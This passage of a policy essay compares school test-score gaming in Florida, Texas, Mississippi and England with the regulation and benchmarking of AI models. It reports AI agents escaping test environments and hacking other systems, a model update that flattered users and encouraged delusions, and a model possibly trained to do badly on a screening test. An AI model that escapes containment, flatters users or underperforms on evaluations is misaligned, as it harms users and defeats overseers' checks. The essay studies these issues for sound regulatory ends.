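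Having an independent body approve each change, as legislators may prefer, does not ensure that the body will know when standards are being lowered. Oklahoma had such a body, and its commissioners approved new standards without seeing the comparison that would have shown them to be easier.

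## Deciding which pupils or models must be tested

The ten pupils in the last section's example scored 20, 31, 42, 50, 55, 57, 58, 66, 74 and 87. Their average is 54, and three of them reach the pass mark of 60. If the two weakest pupils miss the test, the average rises to 61.1 and the pass rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, although nobody has learned anything. If each hour of extra teaching raises one pupil's score by one point, the teacher would need 71 hours to raise the average of all ten pupils to 61.1.

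*Exclusion gaming* means improving a result by changing who or what counts towards it. Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, give a formula for how much it can raise an average score. If scores follow a bell curve and a school leaves out the weakest share *p* of its pupils, the average rises by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / (1 − p) standard deviations. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the score that a share *p* of pupils fall below, and φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) is the height of the curve at that score.

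| Weakest pupils left out | Rise in the average |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 SD |
| 5% | 0.11 SD |
| 10% | 0.19 SD |
| 15% | 0.27 SD |

Leaving the weakest 12% of pupils out of testing could raise a school's average score by 0.23 standard deviations, the same gain that Dee and Jacob credited to No Child Left Behind in fourth-grade mathematics.

### How schools removed weak pupils from the count

Florida began judging schools by a new state test in 1996–97 but ignored the scores of pupils in most disability categories. School staff had considerable influence over which pupils were placed in those categories. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, used 4.3 million yearly pupil records from six large counties to see whether schools started classifying more pupils as disabled. The share of pupils in exempt categories rose from 8.8% in the year before the test to 10.8%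 in its third year. Because the share had already been rising, they compared each pupil's classification before and after the test began and allowed for the existing trend. They estimate that the test raised the chance of an exempt classification by about one percentage point for better-off pupils and about five points for pupils poor enough to get free school lunches.

Five points looks large, given that the exempt share of poor pupils rose only 2.6 points over those years, from 10.6% to 13.2%. The timing is more convincing. Scores first counted against a school in fourth grade, and among poor pupils without an exempt label, the share who acquired one between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. That share did not change between other elementary grades, or between any grades for better-off pupils.

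Brian Jacob found something similar in Chicago, where weak schools faced probation from 1996. By 1998, special education placements had risen by one to three percentage points more than would be expected from earlier trends, mostly in the lowest-scoring schools. Chicago also made pupils pass a test to leave grades three, six and eight. Teachers responded by holding more children back in the grades before those tests, and the share of pupils repeating second grade doubled.

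Some schools seem to have used suspensions to keep weak pupils out of tests. David Figlio studied 41,803 incidents in Florida schools for which two pupils were suspended. Schools always tended to punish the weaker pupil in each pair more harshly, but the gap grew substantially during the testing weeks, according to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006). A state spokeswoman replied that keeping weak pupils away no longer helped schools, because Florida had rewarded improvement since 2002. That is true only if the state measures each pupil's own progress. If it compares this year's school average with last year's, a school that leaves out more weak pupils this year will appear to have improved.

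The cost of each method also affected which ones schools used. From 1999, pupils at a Florida school that received two F grades within four years could leave with a voucher, and the school lost their funding. *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population* (Chakrabarti, 2011) compared schools that narrowly received a first F with schools that narrowly avoided one. Florida did not count pupils who had spent less than two years in a programme for English learners, or pupils in most special education categories. In the first year, the threatened schools moved extra pupils into the excluded English-learner category. The extra pupils in grade four made up 0.31% of the whole school, and those in grade three, who would face the test a year later, made up 0.36%. Together, that is about four children in a school of 600.

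Chakrabarti found no such rise in special education. Parents and specialists had to approve those placements, the extra services cost money, and a separate programme now let any disabled pupil leave with a voucher. Florida schools had used special education for this purpose a few years earlier, before that programme existed. The disadvantages of the label probably explain the change, although Chakrabarti did not test this directly.

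League tables in England count the pupils on a school's roll in January of the year they take their GCSEs, so a school can avoid being judged on a pupil's results by removing the pupil before then. *Off-rolling* means removing a pupil from the roll, without a formal expulsion, mainly for the school's benefit. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, found that about 19,000 pupils, or about 4% of the year group, left their school's roll between the last two years of compulsory secondary schooling in 2016–17. Roughly half did not enrol at another state school. Some of these families had moved or chosen home education, so the figure is an upper limit on off-rolling. Analysts at FFT Education Datalab have proposed counting each pupil at every school they attended, in proportion to the time spent there, so that a school would still be judged partly on the results of pupils it removed.

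The practice continues in Texas, if the reporting that Wainer and colleagues cite is right. Since 2023, the share of Houston high-school pupils who meet the state standard has risen 17 percentage points in biology and 23 in algebra. The journalist Michael Hardy reported that the district had moved thousands of pupils into less demanding courses, which delayed the tests for many of them by at least a year.

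### Rules that require schools to test everyone

In the 1990s, Texas did not count special education pupils in its ratings, and schools could exempt them from the test. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback compared exemptions as the required pass rates changed from year to year, and found that schools with more to gain were more likely to increase exemptions. The effect was moderate. Choi points out in *Included To Be Excluded* that the same incentives did not predict how many pupils schools exempted.

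In 1999, under pressure from disability groups, Texas began to count all special education pupils' scores. About 14% of the state's pupils were in special education, and most of them scored badly. Choi compared schools with many such pupils, which had the most to lose, with schools that had few. For every ten-percentage-point increase in a school's share of special education pupils, the proportion of those pupils who took the test fell by about seven points. Schools were more likely to leave out the weakest pupils. At an average school, a special education pupil in the bottom quarter became 36% less likely to take the test, while one in the top quarter became only 2% less likely.

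Special education pupils' average scores nevertheless rose by about 0.1 SD for each of those extra ten points, but the gain disappeared when Choi followed individual pupils over time. Texas's reform made every score count but did not require every pupil to take the test.

In 2001 the state banned most exemptions, but it also introduced an alternative test for special education pupils and did not count the results until 2004. Schools moved their weak pupils to the alternative test, and participation in the main test did not recover. For each additional ten percentage points in a high school's share of special education pupils, those pupils' graduation rate fell by 0.7 percentage points and their employment rate in their late twenties fell by 1.2 points. Almost all of the harm fell on pupils with low earlier scores.

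Kentucky had a tighter rule, which let schools give an alternative assessment to only 1% to 2% of all pupils, mainly those with severe cognitive disabilities. Koretz (1997), in *The Assessment of Students With Disabilities in Kentucky*, estimates that at least 80% of pupils with disabilities took the regular test. But about 80% of those tested in fourth grade received special help, such as an adult who read out the questions or wrote down the pupil's answers. With some combinations of help, fourth-graders with mild intellectual disabilities scored 0.1 SD higher in science than the average for pupils without disabilities. That is hard to believe, and it means some of the scores were poor evidence of what the pupils knew.

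Koretz also shows why a law needs a minimum participation rate, such as No Child Left Behind's 95%. If a school tests 85% of its pupils and 60% of those pass, it has shown only that 51% of all its pupils can pass. Even with a 95% minimum, a school can raise its average score by 0.11 standard deviations by leaving out its weakest 5%. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 kept the minimum and added a better safeguard, which requires a school to divide its number of proficient pupils by at least 95% of its enrolment, however few it tests. The school in Koretz's example would report 54% instead of 60%, because most of the missing pupils would count as failures.

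That rule can be unfair to schools. In 2015 about a fifth of eligible pupils in New York State refused the tests, mostly because their parents objected. Still, the rule removes most of the reward for leaving out weak pupils, without requiring officials to prove why anyone was absent.

Even NAEP has had this problem. Its rules allow fewer kinds of help than some states' own tests, and schools have excluded pupils who normally rely on that help. In 2013 Maryland excluded more than half of its sampled fourth-graders with disabilities or limited English from the reading test. Federal statisticians can estimate what excluded pupils would have scored, using questionnaires from their schools and the results of similar pupils who took the test. Readers can use these *full-population estimates* to check whether a state would still have risen in the rankings with its excluded pupils included in the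 average. NAEP's governing board has set goals of testing 95% of all sampled pupils and 85% of those with disabilities or limited English.

### Whether Mississippi's reading gains are real

Under a 2013 law, Mississippi makes third-graders who fail a reading test repeat the year. The state rose from 49th in fourth-grade reading on NAEP in 2013 to a tie for eighth in 2024. Wainer and colleagues argue that most of the gain came from keeping weak readers out of fourth grade, where NAEP would have tested them. They estimate that this alone would raise the average score by at least 0.25 standard deviations.

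The article's own figures suggest a smaller rise. In the three school years it lists, Mississippi held back between 7.2% and 9.6% of third-graders, which by the article's formula would raise the average score by 0.15 to 0.19 SD. A rise of 0.25 SD would require leaving out about 13.5% of pupils. Schools also hold back some younger children, but the article says it is unknown how those rates combine.

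A more basic problem is that the formula treats pupils who repeat third grade as if they never take NAEP. The economist Noah Spencer, whose 2024 study credited the reading law with the gains, points out in *Last post on the estimated effects of Mississippi school reforms* (2026) that these pupils typically repeat the grade once, then move up and can take the test a year late.

Suppose the school in the class-of-ten example holds back the pupils who scored 20 and 31, and each gains ten points in the repeated year. The first fourth grade under the new policy has eight pupils and an average of 61.1, up from 54. The next has eight similar pupils plus the two repeaters, who now score 30 and 41, and its average is 56. Most of the jump lasts only one year. The lasting gain of two points comes from the repeaters' extra year of school.

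If Mississippi had only lost its weakest 9%, the score at the 10th percentile would have risen by about 0.37 SD and the score at the 90th by only 0.05 SD. Sizeable gains among strong readers would therefore need some other explanation. The magazine The Argument discusses selection in *A lot of people are way too eager*, its rebuttal of the article, and elsewhere reports gains in every tenth of the distribution.

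Mahmud (2025), in *Does State-Mandated Third-Grade Reading Retention Policy Improve Achievement?*, compared states that required schools to hold back weak readers with states that had similar reading programmes but left the decision to schools. The requirement alone added 0.014 SD, which could be due to chance. Mississippi's full package, which also included teacher training and reading coaches, was associated with gains of 0.10 to 0.16 SD.

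Mississippi may not deserve all the credit for its gains. In a review for NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, Gregory Camilli confirms that the state's scores rose but attributes part of its catching up to falling scores elsewhere. He thinks extensive preparation for the third-grade test may also have affected NAEP results. Wainer and colleagues add that Mississippi ties for only 42nd in eighth-grade reading. This ranking is a good reason to doubt that the gains last, but weak evidence for their explanation, because pupils who repeated third grade would still be a year older than their classmates in eighth grade.

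Retention therefore seems to explain only a small part of the rise. Analysts could be more certain if they compared pupils of the same age instead of the same grade, because holding a child back does not change the child's age.

### How an AI model can fall outside a required test

A school has to find a reason to exempt an enrolled pupil from a test. But an AI developer decides how large to make a model, whether to release it and what to call it, and any of these decisions may mean that a law requiring evaluation doesn't apply to it. These laws are so new that most of the evidence about developers' decisions comes from voluntary reports and public leaderboards.

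California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Its fuller duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's oversight for years.

Some capable models fall below these thresholds. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses at once and by the number of word fragments in its training text. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU threshold. A month later, DeepSeek built a reasoning model on it that roughly matched OpenAI's best released model in mathematics and programming. The EU can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk,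 but somebody has to notice it first. Developers have an incentive to keep models small to avoid a law, but there is no public evidence that any has done so.

However, developers have used narrow definitions to limit their voluntary reporting. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

**Internal models.** Leading developers regularly have stronger models than the ones they sell. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems and said it did not plan to release a model that strong for several months. A law that applies only on release would not cover such a model while the company's own staff used it. California requires large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on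 another schedule. The EU's position is less clear, because the AI Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may not count as on the market.

A developer could therefore escape testing by holding back a release, but nobody has shown that one has done so. A developer that delays a release loses sales, which should discourage it from doing this. That deterrent weakens as internal models become more useful for building the next model.

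**Research exemptions.** The EU Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The scope of this exemption came into dispute in autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies as soon as that month.

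Whatever the courts decide about the exemption, the incidents show that a model can cause harm outside the company while it is still, on paper, a research project. There is also a precedent for using such a label to postpone a report. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without the usual safety documentation, explaining that the model was "experimental", and published the first documentation some weeks later. Like a disability category in Florida, "experimental" was a label that the organisation under scrutiny could apply itself.

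**Differences between tested and released versions.** The tested version of a model can differ from the released one, as happened on Chatbot Arena, a prominent leaderboard that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for its new Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered an experimental version adapted for conversation. When the Arena tested the version that the public could download, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but few readers would have guessed how much the difference affected the ranking.

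Developers also commonly test one version of a model and release another without intending to mislead anyone. OpenAI published impressive results for its o3 model in December 2024 and released a different version of o3 the following April. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organised one of the tests, warned readers that the earlier scores did not apply to the released version.

**Updates after testing.** Developers change models after release, sometimes without changing the name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users, praise bad ideas and encourage delusions, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but not for flattery. The company said it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so the original safety report described a model that users no longer had. California requires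 a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but which updates qualify depends on how the state interprets "substantially".

Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could choose which results to make public, which let them publish only the best. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and said that any developer could test several variants.

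Picking the best variant is ordinary engineering, but its score will be too high. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of ten points. The highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above the variants' true level. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies received different scores. The solution is to retest the variant on new questions after the developer has chosen it, and to count only the second score.

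The leaderboard cases involved no legal duty, so they cannot show how developers will behave under one. But they do show that developers had the means and the motive even when only publicity was at stake.

### A coverage rule for AI models

A workable rule could have four parts:

1. The developer registers every model that exceeds a set amount of training computation, or that matches an already covered model on a short screening test, whatever the developer calls it.
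2. The developer has each registered model tested before anyone outside the team that trained it can use it.
3. A result applies to one version only, including its filters and standing instructions, and lapses after a material change.
4. Until a model has a valid result, the developer must protect it as if it had received the worst one.

The screening test is meant to catch models like DeepSeek's, which are capable but cheap to train. Legislators must decide how low to set the computation threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover more companies than one of 10²⁶ and put more of the burden on smaller ones. The screening test makes the higher threshold safer, but a developer could train a model to do badly on it, so the regulator should be able to add a model to the register.

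The second part needs an exception for research, because laboratories train too many experimental models to evaluate them all fully. The boundary should depend on facts that an inspector can check, such as how many people use the model and whether it can reach the internet. Florida's experience also suggests that the exemption should carry some disadvantage for the developer. If developers could not use an exempt model to write product code or train its successor, they would have little reason to call a working model an experiment.

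For the third part, software can compute a short code called a *hash* from a model's weights. Even a tiny change to the weights gives a different code, so an inspector can confirm that the tested and released weights are the same. Filters and instructions need their own record, because the hash does not cover them. It is harder to decide which changes require a new test. Retesting after every small update would be slow and expensive, but a developer that judges for itself which changes are "material" could let small changes add up to a large one without a new test. One compromise is to run a short test on every update and a full test on a random sample of updates chosen by the regulator.

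The fourth part copies the American rule that counts most missing pupils as failures. The regulator would not need to prove why a model went untested, but it would have to decide how strict the default protections should be and how long a developer may operate under them while waiting for an evaluator. A strict default could hold up harmless models for months if evaluators are scarce, while a lenient one may make it easier for developers to accept the default protections than to have their models tested, much as Texas schools found it easier to exempt pupils than to teach them.

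## Choosing the test content

Once a law specifies which models to test, someone must choose the test questions. Developers will prepare their models for those questions, as teachers prepared their pupils, and the choice of questions affects how much good that preparation does.

### Kinds of test preparation

When scores matter to a school, its teachers may spend more time teaching, work harder or find better ways to explain things. Supporters of accountability hope for these responses, which raise scores because pupils have learned more. Teachers can also cheat, which raises scores without any added learning. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) concentrates on two responses that are harder to judge, reallocation and coaching.

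*Reallocation* means moving time and effort towards what the test covers. Pupils benefit if a mathematics teacher drops a minor topic to teach percentages properly. If the dropped topic matters as much as percentages but is never tested, scores rise while pupils' overall grasp of mathematics may not improve.

*Coaching* means preparing pupils for incidental features of the test, such as its layout, its scoring rules or the numbers examiners like to use. Koretz found an example in a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests. Examiners often set questions on Pythagoras's theorem using right-angled triangles whose sides are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, so the book advised pupils to memorise the most common sets. A pupil who had memorised them could find the longest side of a triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 without knowing the theorem, but couldn't do so if the short sides were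 4 and 6. Coaching can make a score more accurate if the format is so strange that unprepared pupils would score lower than their knowledge warrants. Otherwise it usually inflates scores or wastes time.

Examiners need different defences against reallocation and coaching. After reallocation, pupils can do what they got right, but they may not be able to do the topics the test left out. Examiners can discourage reallocation by changing which topics they test. After coaching, even correct answers are misleading, so examiners also have to change how they ask about each topic.

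Many officials hoped to avoid the problem by matching the test to the curriculum, so that teaching to the test would mean teaching the curriculum. Writing in Education Week in 2008, Koretz replied that a test can match the curriculum and still cover only a small part of what matters, which gives teachers a reason to neglect the rest. New York's eighth-grade curriculum, for example, included one standard about the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines and another about representing numerical information in several ways, without saying which was more important. In its first four years, the state test included six questions on the first standard and none on the second. All six questions matched the curriculum, but any teacher who read past tests could see which standard to skip. Kentucky's legislature required the state test to reflect the same frameworks as NAEP, and state scores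 still rose much faster than NAEP scores.

Koretz also doubts that official standards cover everything people want to know from a score. An employer near Washington, D.C., may hire school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the city, and will expect the same mathematics from all of them, whatever their local standards included. An AI evaluation that follows a developer's safety framework exactly would have the same limitation, because a model can harm people in ways the framework left out. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) recommends redesigning the tests, setting attainable targets and relying on several measures as well as professional judgement.

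### How rewards draw effort from untested work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the debate over teachers' pay to show why an employer may do best to offer no reward for measured performance. Only some of a teacher's tasks are easy to measure. In their model, the teacher freely divides limited attention among all the tasks, so spending time on one makes the others harder to do. Rewarding the measured tasks therefore discourages work on the unmeasured ones.

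Suppose a teacher has 100 hours for two equally important topics, and only one is on the test. Pupils' mastery of a topic, as a percentage, is ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours teach more than the last few. The teacher cares equally about both topics, but also receives a bonus for each point on the test. If that bonus is worth *b* times as much to the teacher as a point of mastery, the teacher will choose the number of hours on the tested topic, *h*, that maximises

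(1 + b) × 10√h + 10√(100 − h).

The best choice satisfies h / (100 − h) = (1 + b)².

| Size of bonus (*b*) | Hours on the tested topic | Mastery of the tested topic | Mastery of the untested topic | Average mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 1/3 | 64 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 1 | 80 | 89% | 45% | 67% |
| 2 | 90 | 95% | 32% | 63% |

As the bonus grows, the test score rises and average mastery falls. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own version, the worker has no preference between the tasks, so any bonus would move all 100 hours to the tested topic, and pupils would master 100% of it and none of the other. They find that a fixed wage is best if the unmeasured task is essential, even when the measure of the other task is perfectly reliable. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for teachers.

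The example leaves out the main argument for rewards, that they may lead people to work more. With *b* equal to 1, the teacher would have to work about 111 hours to bring average mastery back to 71%, and any hours beyond that would leave pupils better off. The gains in mathematics under No Child Left Behind suggest that some of its pressure had this effect.

Comparisons between schools can hide the teaching time lost to test preparation. In a hypothetical example from an Education Next article, every school spends three weeks preparing for the test. The best schools still get the best scores, so the test seems to work, but all the pupils have lost three weeks of lessons.

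Besides weaker rewards, the model supports two remedies: measuring more of the work, and dividing it so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. An AI company could have one team run the required tests while a second team looks for dangers that the tests miss. A regulator could ask how many people and how much computing power the second team has, since companies will be tempted to cut that team first.

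### Predictable questions in state tests

Teachers can neglect untested topics only if they can predict which topics will be left out, and often they could. Koretz describes a study he conducted with Rebecca Holcombe and Jennifer Jennings on mathematics tests from 2006 to 2008. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58% of the state's standards, while Massachusetts's eighth-grade test covered 90%. Even in Massachusetts, a single standard supplied at least 15% of the points on the tenth-grade test every year.

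Questions on the same standard also looked alike. Over five years, New York asked 12 questions about applying percentages. Eleven gave pupils a number and a percentage to multiply, and sometimes also asked them to add the result to the original number or subtract it. Another standard required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 7 × 10⁵. Four of the five questions on it listed four such numbers and asked which was largest. Koretz shows how a teacher could prepare pupils for these questions without teaching the notation. The teacher could tell them to pick the number with the largest exponent and, if two tie, the one that begins with the larger number.

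In a 2014 study that Koretz cites, Jennings and Jonathan Bearak found that pupils improved more on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier tests. This suggests that teachers used those tests to decide what to teach, but it does not prove it, because examiners may have given more weight to standards that teachers considered important anyway.

Kentucky's state test in the early 1990s relied heavily on written answers and practical tasks, which reformers hoped would be worth teaching to. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, surveyed teachers and principals across the state. Teachers credited their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. This is fairly convincing, because they had little reason to play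 down their own success. It also suggests that removing multiple-choice questions does not prevent coaching. Most principals nevertheless thought that the programme's benefits balanced or outweighed its burdens.

Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, rejects the idea that high stakes lead to teaching to the test and so to inflated scores. Phelps revisits a 1980s scandal in which the doctor John Cannell found that every state using nationally standardised tests reported that its pupils scored above average. Cannell blamed cheating by educators. Cheating may well explain some suspicious gains, but it would not explain why pupils gained most on the standards tested most often.

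Examiners have reasons for making tests predictable. Adapting an old question is cheaper than writing a new one, and unfamiliar questions can provoke protests from teachers and parents. Similar questions also make it easier to compare scores from year to year. According to Koretz, examiners who ignore the drawbacks of predictability produce estimates of achievement that are more precise but often badly misleading.

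### Rewards based on rank

To find out whether this year's pupils know more than last year's, examiners have to place two different tests on one scale. They often do so by repeating some questions, and teachers can coach pupils for those. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a way to reward teachers that needs no common scale:

1. Officials compare each pupil with others who began the year at the same level and in similar classes.
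2. At the end of the year, all of them take the same new test.
3. Each pupil receives a rank within the comparison group, expressed as the share of peers they did at least as well as.
4. Each teacher receives a bonus proportional to the sum of their pupils' ranks.

A teacher whose three pupils have ranks of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.35 would have a total of 1.65, compared with about 1.5 for an average teacher. Because nobody has to compare this year's scores with last year's, examiners can change every question and the whole format. There is also no cut score, so teachers gain nothing by concentrating on pupils just below one, and officials have nothing to lower. To find out whether pupils in general are improving, officials would give a separate no-stakes test to a sample of schools.

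*Pay by Design* tested the scheme in a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China. It reported that teachers with rank-based bonuses outperformed those whose bonuses depended on their class's average score or average gain, and that pupils across the whole class benefited. The trial compared ways of turning scores into pay, so it is better evidence for the bonus than for the claim that new questions prevent coaching. Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does not address cheating or untested qualities such as curiosity. They also warn that competition between teachers in the same school could discourage them from helping one another.

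Ranking would be a poor basis for an AI law. There are only a few leading developers, and the safest of five dangerous models may still be too dangerous to release. But AI regulators can change the questions and still compare results across years, because they can give the new test to an old model. A stored copy of last year's model stays the same, whereas last year's pupils have since learned and forgotten things. Suppose the old model scored 60% on last year's test and scores 50% on this year's. The new questions are evidently harder, so a new model that scores 60% on them is better than the old one, even though each scored 60% on its own year's test. The regulator should use several old models, since a set of questions may suit one of them.

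### How developers prepare models for benchmarks

AI developers compare models on standard tests called *benchmarks*. They also train models on much of the public internet, where many benchmark questions and answers appear, so a model can be well prepared for a benchmark without anyone intending it.

Programming benchmarks provide some of the clearest cases. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a 2023 finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. In SWE-bench, a later benchmark, models must repair real faults in open-source software, but the human repairs had been public for years. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the description of a fault and asked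 which file contained it. The best result was 76% on the benchmark's tasks and 53% on tasks from software outside it. Some of that gap may come from general familiarity with popular software. But in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the main version of the benchmark, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the repairs or task details from memory.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test without using any of its questions, much as teachers shift lessons towards tested topics. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt found that newer models did better than older ones on popular tests of knowledge and mathematics, even after allowing for the computation used in training. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks,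 the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Giving every model the same preparation may therefore allow a fairer comparison than trying to ban preparation.

A test's format also affects scores. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Norah Alzahrani and colleagues made small changes to a multiple-choice benchmark, such as reordering the answers, and some models shifted by as many as eight places in the ranking. A developer who knows the format can train a model to handle it well, much as a teacher can coach students for a test.

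Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, compare this to exam-driven schooling. They argue that a benchmark score mixes a model's skill at taking the test with its ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and they propose an audit of how far to trust the score. In the control condition, one copy of a model passes the full question to another copy, which answers it. In the other condition, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their versions. Damaged questions should not be easier than intact ones, so if the model does better on them, the researchers suspect that the fragments have helped it recall the benchmark.

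They tried this on 12 models, using 100 multiple-choice questions from one public benchmark. Five models beat their control score with one damaged version of each question, and ten did with eight versions. Results varied a lot between models. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its control score in all nine settings, while DeepSeek-Chat did so in only one.

A simpler explanation for part of this is that nine damaged versions may together contain the whole question, and reading it in nine wordings could help a model that has never seen it. In the fairest comparison, which uses a single damaged version, 150 correct answers became wrong and 112 wrong answers became correct, about what one would expect without contamination. The results would be more convincing if the control had also used up to nine copies, each passing on the intact question. The audit is promising, but it has not yet been shown to detect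 contamination.

### Public and private questions

Keeping questions secret makes contamination less likely, but it also makes mistakes in the test harder for outsiders to find. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, whose publisher protects questions in current use but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

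Test questions are harder to keep secret in AI evaluations than in school exams, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the developer every question in full, while a pupil leaves an exam remembering a few. The EU's power to make developers switch off logging is therefore important to any private test there.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions. Truong and colleagues warn that a company may run a private benchmark while selling services to the developers it ranks. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's private mathematics benchmark, and had access to many of the problems. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it complied.

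A test can also be unpredictable without a secret collection of questions. Truong and colleagues describe economic models in which the person being judged knows the possible scoring rules but not which one will apply, and so has to spread their effort. In the two-topic example, suppose a coin toss after the lessons decides which topic is tested. The teacher's best choice is then to spend 50 hours on each, however large the bonus, and the test does not get longer. A regulator could similarly publish a long list of dangers and choose at random which to test in depth.

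The economist Eric Hanushek, whom Koretz quotes, suggested making the question bank so large that officials could publish it in advance. A pupil who learned the answers to every question would have learned the subject. This is a good idea for schools but risky for AI, because a model can memorise far more answers than a pupil can, without necessarily learning the general skill. New York published all its questions after using them once, and even this helped teachers prepare for the next year's test, because the new questions were so similar. Regulators can safely publish old questions, and let outsiders check them for errors, only if the new ones are different enough.

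### China's required tests for chatbots

China already tests AI models against official pass marks. Most generative AI models there need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before public release, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out what to test and has been in force since November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but officials can use it when they register and test services.

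The standard covers 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some of the concerns in an earlier version are widely shared abroad, while others are specific to Chinese censorship. The assessment uses three banks of questions.

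| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The largest bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning political and social values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and whoever compiles the bank decides what the rest cover. All three banks need updating at least once a month.

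The third bank, of questions that a chatbot should answer, is a sensible precaution because without it a developer could pass by making the chatbot refuse anything to do with politics. Its questions cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so they overlap in subject with those the chatbot should refuse. This applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of measuring the work that people would otherwise neglect.

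The standard is weaker on predictability. As one way to make a model safer, it suggests building a bank of risky test questions, using them to improve the model and then retesting it. It lists this bank separately from the three used for assessment, but its rules for compiling the banks do not prohibit the same questions from appearing in both. A developer could therefore train a model on a question and then count its answer towards the pass mark. Monthly updates would help only if the new questions differed from the old ones in more than wording.

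In 2024, before this standard existed, the regulator already required each company to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 that its model would decline, according to Language Log. Officials also ran their own tests, with questions on political topics and President Xi Jinping (Euronews, 2024). An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times that a special team carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

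Some companies added software that replaced a chatbot's answers in real time, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* Such software helps less on the main test under the 2025 standard, which defines a model's output as what the model produces before any other processing. By December 2025, specialised agencies were helping companies pass, much as tutors prepare American teenagers for the SAT, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025).

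The test may be working despite the preparation industry. The Chinese government wants chatbots to avoid certain statements in every conversation. Training on the agencies' practice questions may achieve this, or it may only teach models to recognise the usual questions, which would make the pass rate misleading. There seems to be no public evidence on which has happened.

### When training on similar questions is useful

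A developer that trains a model to refuse thousands of requests for help with weapons is doing what most safety laws are meant to encourage. The training is useful to the extent that the model also refuses weapons requests unlike those in its training.

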